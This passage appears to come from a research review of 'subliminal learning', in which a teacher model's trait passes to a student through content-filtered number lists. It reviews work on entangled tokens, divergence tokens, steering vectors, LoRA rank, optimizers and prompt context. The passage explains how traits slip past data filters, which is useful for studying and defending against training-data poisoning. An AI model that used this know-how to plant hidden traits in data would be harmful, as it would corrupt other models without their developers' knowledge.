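*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this more systematically, using small Pythia and OLMo models that had not yet been trained to chat. Some teacher-student pairs differed in the random weights from which pretraining started, and others in the order or content of the pretraining text. As usual, the students trained on filtered numbers. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median increase among those students, in percentage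 points.

| Teacher's and student's base models | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and text | 37% | 2.5 |
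| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models therefore does occur, but it is usually weak. Of the students whose Pythia teacher differed in both respects, 5,010 beat every control. By chance, more than 586 would do so only one time in twenty. The largest increase in that group was 61 points. But the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

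In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) show that a student digit classifier doesn't need to share all of its teacher's starting weights either. They gave the student new random weights in its hidden layers but kept its output layers the same as the teacher's. The student still learned to recognize digits when it had enough extra outputs to match. When they replaced the weights of the digit outputs instead, its accuracy stayed at chance. A fully shared starting point is therefore enough to ensure a small step in the right direction, but transfer doesn't require it.

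There are at least two proposals for why separate models usually transfer so little through numbers. Vo and colleagues cite a conjecture that different models represent number sequences differently. Blank and colleagues found that the direction associated with a trait in one model most reliably predicted numbers written by that same model, and that OLMo's directions worsened its predictions of Qwen's numbers.

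Traits transfer between different models more easily through full probabilities than through sampled tokens. When Tang and colleagues had the student write ordinary text and trained it on the teacher's full probabilities for that text, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In their main comparison of small Pythia models, pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage. But the filter applied only to the text, so the training still included the teacher's probabilities for words such as "bear". In a related test that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from those tokens left almost no transfer from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one.

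### What is still surprising

Samples can still be harmful after content filtering, contrary to what was assumed. Whatever the text is about, it can pass the filter and still contain statistical evidence of the trait, and a student that starts from the same parameters as the teacher did will, on average, move toward the teacher in its first training step.

The size of the effect is harder to explain. A step in the right direction could have raised the probability of "eagle" by only a thousandth of a percentage point, but in the best setting the share of answers naming eagles rose from 4.7% to 71.9%. The theorem also doesn't predict which traits or models will show an effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found almost no effect in Llama 3.1, while Blank and colleagues found some in the same model. Above all, the student could have fitted the numbers by changing only how it writes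 numbers, and the theorem doesn't explain why so much of the change also affects what it says about animals.

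## Where the signal sits in the sampled text

Training on numbers can change a student's answers about animals. To explain this, researchers have looked for a signal in numbers tied to the animal's name, in the few positions where the trait changes the teacher's next token, and in a single direction in the model's activations. These explanations differ on which samples carry the trait, and therefore on which decoding rules would remove it.

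### Numbers tied to an animal

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, propose that the trait is transmitted through particular numbers. Because all the logits come from one much smaller hidden state, raising the logit of "owl" also raises the logits of some unrelated tokens. They call these tokens entangled, and found that "owl" was entangled with "087" in Qwen2.5.

On this account, the instruction to love owls raises the teacher's logit for "owl" even while the teacher is writing numbers, which makes "087" slightly more common in its lists. The student learns to write "087" more often. Because the link between "owl" and "087" works in both directions, the student's logit for "owl" rises too.

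The shifts are small, so the account depends on many random draws. Zur and colleagues put the count at about 30,000 and suggest that this is enough to leak the teacher's logits. That depends on how many numbers shift in probability. If only one does, from 0.0010 to 0.0012 as in the earlier example, 30,000 draws provide about 0.6 nats of evidence, which less than doubles the odds that the teacher has the trait. If the trait makes fifty such numbers a fifth more likely and fifty others a fifth less likely, the same draws provide about 60 nats.

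Zur and colleagues also tested the link between numbers and animals without any training. They told Qwen2.5 in its system prompt that it loved a certain number, then asked for its favorite animal. With "23", the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. With "087", "owl" started at 1% and became one of the five most likely answers. This worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 of 18 for subliminal learning in the original experiments. For most animals in those experiments, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in number lists from that animal's teacher than in lists from the other teachers.

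When GPT-4.1 nano wrote its number lists using only tokens with a probability above 5%, the trait still transferred, but the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. Zur and colleagues conclude that low-probability tokens contribute to the effect but do not fully explain it.

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) lists four meanings of "entangled": the animal and the number vary together in the model's outputs, their rows in the output matrix point in similar directions, the animal is readable from a hidden state, or that hidden state controls the answer. Evidence for one does not establish the others. The prompting test shows a link in the model's behavior, but telling a model that it loves a number is different from training it to write that number. Tokenizers also complicate the measurements, because a string such as "087" may be one token in one model and several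 in another.

The student's preference is also more specific than a simple tie between tokens would make it. If training just raised the logit of "cat", the student should sometimes name the cat as its least favorite animal, but Blank and colleagues report that it never does. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the teacher's animal rose by between 0.29 and 0.47 after questions about preferences, but by only 0.018 on average after prompts where an animal would be out of place.

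### Number counts without their context

The leakage account suggests that a student could learn the trait just from how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues tested this by counting how often each number came first in 10,000 lists from a teacher with a trait. They then took lists from the original model and replaced every number with a random draw from those counts. The new lists had the teacher's number frequencies, but no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it.

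In three Pythia models and for four animals, students trained on these lists acquired 40–92% of the preference that the teacher's own lists produced. In four OLMo models, the figure for elephants was 5–36%. Number frequencies alone can therefore carry much of the signal. They are far easier for a student to estimate than the teacher's probabilities after every prefix, because there are only a thousand three-digit numbers and 10,000 draws supply an average of ten of each.

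In earlier tests on larger chat models, by contrast, the order of the numbers did seem to matter. When researchers shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its lists, which preserves the counts but not the order, transfer fell sharply in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. The length of the lists may explain part of the difference. In a separate analysis of 102 Pythia teachers that favored dogs, the typical teacher wrote only about two numbers before stopping, which leaves little order to carry a signal. The teacher's checkpoint also matters. For dogs in one Pythia model, number frequencies alone preserved 62% of the effect when the teacher came from the end of pretraining, and approximately all of it at two earlier checkpoints.

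### Positions where the next token changes

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues tested the entanglement account in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025). According to Blank and colleagues, students still acquired the trait when they trained only on tokens not entangled with the animal. Schrodi's group instead traced the signal to a sparse set of divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the effect disappeared when the group masked these tokens so that the student did not train on them.

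Divergence tokens explain how greedy output can carry a trait even though it doesn't reveal the teacher's other probabilities. Suppose that at some point in a list, the original model gives "4" a probability of 0.41 and "7" a probability of 0.39, and the trait swaps these probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the original model writes "4" and the teacher with the trait writes "7", so a small change in the probabilities is enough to change the token.

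With greedy decoding, the trait's effect on training is correspondingly larger, by a factor of fifty at this position. The effect here is the difference in the average push on the logit of "7" between a student trained on text from the teacher with the trait and a control student trained on text from the original model. With random samples, this difference is 0.02, the gap between the two models' probabilities for "7". With greedy text, it is 1, because "7" is always the target for one student and never for the other.

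Greedy text shows the trait only where it changes the model's top choice. Masking the divergence tokens should therefore remove the whole effect, since the remaining targets are what the original model would have written. This doesn't hold for random samples, because small shifts in probability at the other positions still affect how often each token appears.

### Greedy text and higher temperatures

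In the temperature tests in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, greedy text worked best for cats and higher temperatures for eagles. The greedy lists differed from each other because the prompts began with different numbers.

The result for cats is hard to reconcile with leakage through rare tokens. Greedy decoding never picks a token from the tail of the teacher's distribution, yet for cats it worked better than random sampling. Entanglement could still play some part if it occasionally made a number entangled with cats the teacher's top choice.

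The researchers suggest that the best temperature depends on how confident the teacher is at the divergence tokens. If it is highly confident in a digit that the original model would not have chosen, greedy decoding selects that digit every time. If it spreads its probability over several digits, greedy decoding hides the differences among them, but sampling at a higher temperature reveals them. At a very high temperature, all digits become almost equally likely and the signal disappears.

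An invented example shows how a higher temperature can help. Suppose there are only two possible digits, and the trait doubles the probability of the less likely one from 0.01 to 0.02. Greedy text contains no trace of the trait. At a temperature of 1, each draw provides 0.0039 nats of evidence on average. At a temperature of 2, the two probabilities become 0.091 and 0.125, and each draw provides an average of 0.0062 nats, over 50% more.

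The explanation remains a hypothesis, and the researchers leave a closer study of the models' confidence to future work. They found that the random seed used to generate a dataset affected transfer much more than the seed used to train the student. Two sets of 10,000 lists from the same teacher can therefore differ considerably in how well they pass on a trait, as one would expect if a small number of draws carried most of the signal.

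### One direction in the activations

Entanglement and divergence tokens help show where the signal is in the text, and Blank and colleagues study what the student learns from it. As a model reads text, each layer passes on a vector of activations. Adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to these activations can push the model toward a topic or a style. Blank and colleagues argue that the instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar one.

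They define both vectors as average differences. Let $h(s,x)$ be the original model's activations when it reads the system prompt $s$ followed by the request $x$, and let $h'(s,x)$ be the trained student's. Then

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h'(s_{\text{neutral}},x)-h(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big]$$

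The requests ask for numbers. The teacher's vector measures what the instruction about cats changes, and the student's vector measures what training changes.

During training, the student's activations moved steadily toward the teacher's vector. In a control student trained on numbers written under a neutral prompt, the cosine similarity with the teacher's vector stayed at about 0.1. Blank and colleagues then tested whether each vector was sufficient and necessary for the effect in Qwen and Gemma models.

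| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the student's vector to the original model as it answers | It names the trait much more often |
| Restore the original model's value along that direction in the trained student | More than half of the effect disappears |
| Add the teacher's vector to an uninstructed model as it writes numbers | Its student acquires the trait |
| Remove the teacher's vector from an instructed teacher as it writes numbers | Its student acquires almost none of the trait |

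In a repeat of the tests, the Qwen teacher had learned to prefer cats through fine-tuning instead of instructions. Adding the student's vector to the original model reproduced 58% of the preference, and removing it from the student eliminated over 80%, so the vector explains most but not all of the effect.

If this account is right, the student needs to learn only the one direction that links the numbers to the animal, which is far less than the teacher's full distribution. Every list can provide evidence about that direction.

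Blank and colleagues measured how much the vector affects the numbers by using the original Qwen model to predict lists from the teacher instructed to love cats. With no system prompt, the model's average loss was 0.727 per token. Adding half the teacher's vector at a single position in the prompt, in every layer, reduced the loss by 0.045, while putting the actual instruction about cats in the prompt reduced it by 0.141. An observer who had the model and could try the right instruction would therefore gain about 14 nats of evidence from a hundred tokens, enough to multiply the odds in favor of that instruction by more than a million. The simple classifier that van der Weijden and colleagues trained on single lists barely beat guessing, but it did not have the model's probabilities to compare.

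### Predicting which traits transfer

The steering-vector account predicts that a trait will transfer only if its vector can change the model's answers. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added the teacher's vector to the original Qwen model and recorded how often it named the animal. These rates correlated at 0.752 with the rates for students trained on the numbers. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of those preferences transferred. Steering worked well for peacocks, but the student had not acquired the preference after two epochs of training. It had after ten.

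When Blank and colleagues steered a teacher with a random vector, its student's activations moved in that vector's direction, but the student gained no recognizable trait. This would explain why some students fit their teacher's numbers without any visible change in their preferences.

Tang and colleagues question how much the vector adds as a predictor. Among 102 Pythia teachers that favored dogs to different degrees, steering also had a strong rank correlation with transfer, 0.796. But the teacher's preference for dogs predicted transfer slightly better, and the relationship with steering disappeared after they adjusted for that preference. Both this result and Blank and colleagues' can be true, because Tang and colleagues held the animal fixed while Blank and colleagues compared different animals. Even so, a correlation between steering and transfer is weaker evidence for the account than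 the tests that removed the vector.

### The role of the optimizer

It is less clear how a vector gets into the student from noisy samples. Blank and colleagues found that the gradient from the teacher's lists has a small but consistent component along the teacher's vector. In their experiments, training with Adam turned this component into a preference, but training with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did not. SGD uses one learning rate for all parameters, while Adam shrinks the steps of parameters that have large gradients and enlarges the others.

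The researchers traced the failure of SGD to a small fraction of the LoRA parameters, whose large gradients dominated every update. When they froze the 10% of parameters that Adam would have slowed the most and gave all the others the same step size, the preference transferred. SGD still failed when they raised its learning rate until its final training loss matched Adam's, so a student can fit the numbers well without acquiring the preference.

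Other experiments contradict the claim that an adaptive optimizer is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports similar transfer with SGD and AdamW, a common version of Adam. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the SGD result. Tang and colleagues later found that, when they trained Pythia with LoRA, SGD transferred preferences for dogs and lions at least as strongly as AdamW. The best learning rate for SGD was several hundred times larger than for AdamW, which suggests that a poor learning rate can be mistaken for a failure of the optimizer.

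### Adapter size and the supply of text

The addition that LoRA makes to each frozen weight matrix $W_0$, called an adapter, is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition. With a rank of 1, the adapter can change the matrix's output in only one direction. A higher rank allows changes in more directions, and full fine-tuning removes the limit.

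*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that transfer rose and then fell as LoRA rank increased. The table shows how often Qwen students named the teacher's animal, in percent.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
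| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 29.3 |

Under full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared, and the researchers conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. They suggest that at some ranks the adapter can most easily reproduce the teacher's digits by adopting the preference that produced them, while a less restricted student can learn the digits without the preference. At ranks below 64, the strongest single direction in the adapter's weights was enough to recover most of the effect, which supports this explanation and agrees with the steering-vector account.

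Those students all trained on 10,000 lists at the same learning rate. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, varied both the number of lists and the learning rate. With 10,000 lists and a separate learning rate for each rank, the inverted U disappeared. Low-rank students acquired the preference for cats well, but students trained at rank 256 or with full fine-tuning did not acquire it at any learning rate.

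More text changed that result too. With 250,000 lists, students of every rank acquired preferences for owls and dogs, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the number of lists rose toward a million. Extra training on the same lists did not make up for having fewer of them. Students that trained on 10,000 lists for up to 40 epochs improved, but never caught up with students that saw 25,800 lists twice.

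Feng suggests that divergence tokens explain the benefit of fresh text. Many changes to the student could account for the teacher's choice at one divergence token, but only the true trait fits all of them. New lists add distinct divergence tokens, while repeated lists add none. This idea does not explain why high ranks need so much more text than low ranks. In a different set-up, where students learned from pairs of better and worse responses instead of number lists, transfer became stronger as the rank rose.

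The samples in some of these datasets were also less random than they appeared. Blank and colleagues used the same random seed for all of the roughly 30,000 requests that generated the lists they released, so every reply started from the same random state. Feng found that the first number in each reply had an entropy of 6.7 bits, compared with 9.6 bits in newly generated lists. That is roughly the difference between choosing evenly among 100 numbers and among 780.

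A null result may also depend on how researchers test for the trait. In one run with full fine-tuning, the student almost never named cats for the first thousand steps, then suddenly began to. The probability it gave to "cat" had been rising smoothly from the start. The test sampled answers with top-p and top-k limits, which filtered out the word until it was likely enough to pass them.

Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning, using only 10,000 lists and a small Pythia model. Transfer occurred with SGD, but not with AdamW at any of the eight learning rates they tried. They trained the students for 20 epochs, and the students that showed strong transfer became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Together with Feng's results, this shows that LoRA makes subliminal learning easier but isn't necessary for it.

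### The prompt around the numbers

In the student's training data, each list of numbers follows a system prompt. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that the preference often appears only when testing uses the same prompt. The original model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers, and the table shows how often students with a rank-32 adapter did.

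| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The figure of 12.9% may be close to the usual rate for the empty prompt rather than a weak remnant of the preference, since students that trained with the ChatGPT prompt scored almost the same when tested with an empty one. Matching prompts did not guarantee transfer. Students that trained and tested with the ChatGPT prompt named wolves almost every time but showed hardly any preference for cats or owls when those were the teacher's animals.

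The researchers then switched the adapter on and off at individual tokens. Most of the effect remained when the adapter was on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and most of it disappeared when the adapter was on everywhere except there. The signal was concentrated in the early layers, as if the student had learned to associate "Qwen" with the animal. When the prompt was empty, the formatting tokens that mark the start and end of each turn played the same role.

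This limits what a student learns from samples. Standard training gives the student number lists in one fixed context, so it isn't trained to apply the trait in others. It also means a test with a different system prompt could miss a preference the student has.

### Text that contains more than the student learns

A student's failure to acquire a trait does not show that the samples lacked it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, looked for the teacher's instructions in the number lists by searching for a system prompt instead of training the model's weights. Let $P_s$ be the original model's distribution over replies under system prompt $s$, and let $s^\star$ be the teacher's prompt. The average loss on the teacher's replies is then

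$$\mathcal{L}(s)=H(P_{s^\star})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{s^\star}\,\|\,P_s)$$

averaged over the requests. This is the same decomposition of cross-entropy that applies to any student. The divergence is zero for the teacher's own prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt. Enough unfiltered samples at a temperature of 1 would therefore identify the prompt exactly. Real datasets are finite and filtered, so the proof only suggests that a search might work.

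The method first uses gradient descent to find 128 artificial token vectors that help the model predict the lists. It then prompts the model to put those vectors into words, and builds the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that best predict the numbers. On lists from Qwen teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 runs produced a readable prompt that named the right animal. A language model that proposed prompts after reading examples from the lists never named the right animal.

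Much of what distinguishes the teacher's number lists can be matched without its preference for an animal. On held-out lists, the loss was 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt and 0.410 with the teacher's prompt. One search method produced a gibberish prompt that mentioned no animal and barely changed the model's preferences, but it reduced the loss to 0.452, about 60% of the way from the default prompt's loss to the teacher's.

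Hu and colleagues found the animal's name even in datasets that had little effect on students, including lists from two Llama 3 models. They then added 16 meaningless tokens or emojis to some students' system prompts during both training and testing. For other students, they trained only the embedding matrix, which turns each input token into a vector. Both changes strengthened transfer, and both produced it in the Llama models. Training only the output matrix, which is the same size, did not have a comparable effect.

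The extra tokens may give the student more places to store something like the teacher's instructions. This fits the finding that the adapter has most of its effect at the word "Qwen". Schrodi's group also found that training a single early layer can be enough. These results suggest that the effect depends on how the student processes its prompt, rather than on the output matrix, where entangled tokens would share directions.

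### Agreements and direct conflicts

Some of the explanations are compatible. A steering vector could change the teacher's top choice at a few positions, creating divergence tokens, and shift the frequencies of many numbers elsewhere. Greedy text would preserve only the changed top choices, while random samples would preserve both effects. Madl argues more generally that the proposed mechanisms are not mutually exclusive, because different experiments activate different ones. Similarities in the output matrix were essential in Madl's own experiment, where the student's loss left out the favored token, but this doesn't show that they are the main route when the text contains only numbers.

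Other findings are harder to reconcile. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students imitate a steering vector if their teacher was steered, but not if the teacher was given instructions. Blank and colleagues found the opposite for teachers with instructions, and their explanation of the standard experiment depends on that result. The same study found that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student increased transfer 2.7-fold in Gemma and 1.8-fold in Llama. Hu and colleagues could also recover a trait from the text of steered teachers, but much less reliably than from teachers with instructions, perhaps because no short prompt describes everything a steering vector changes.
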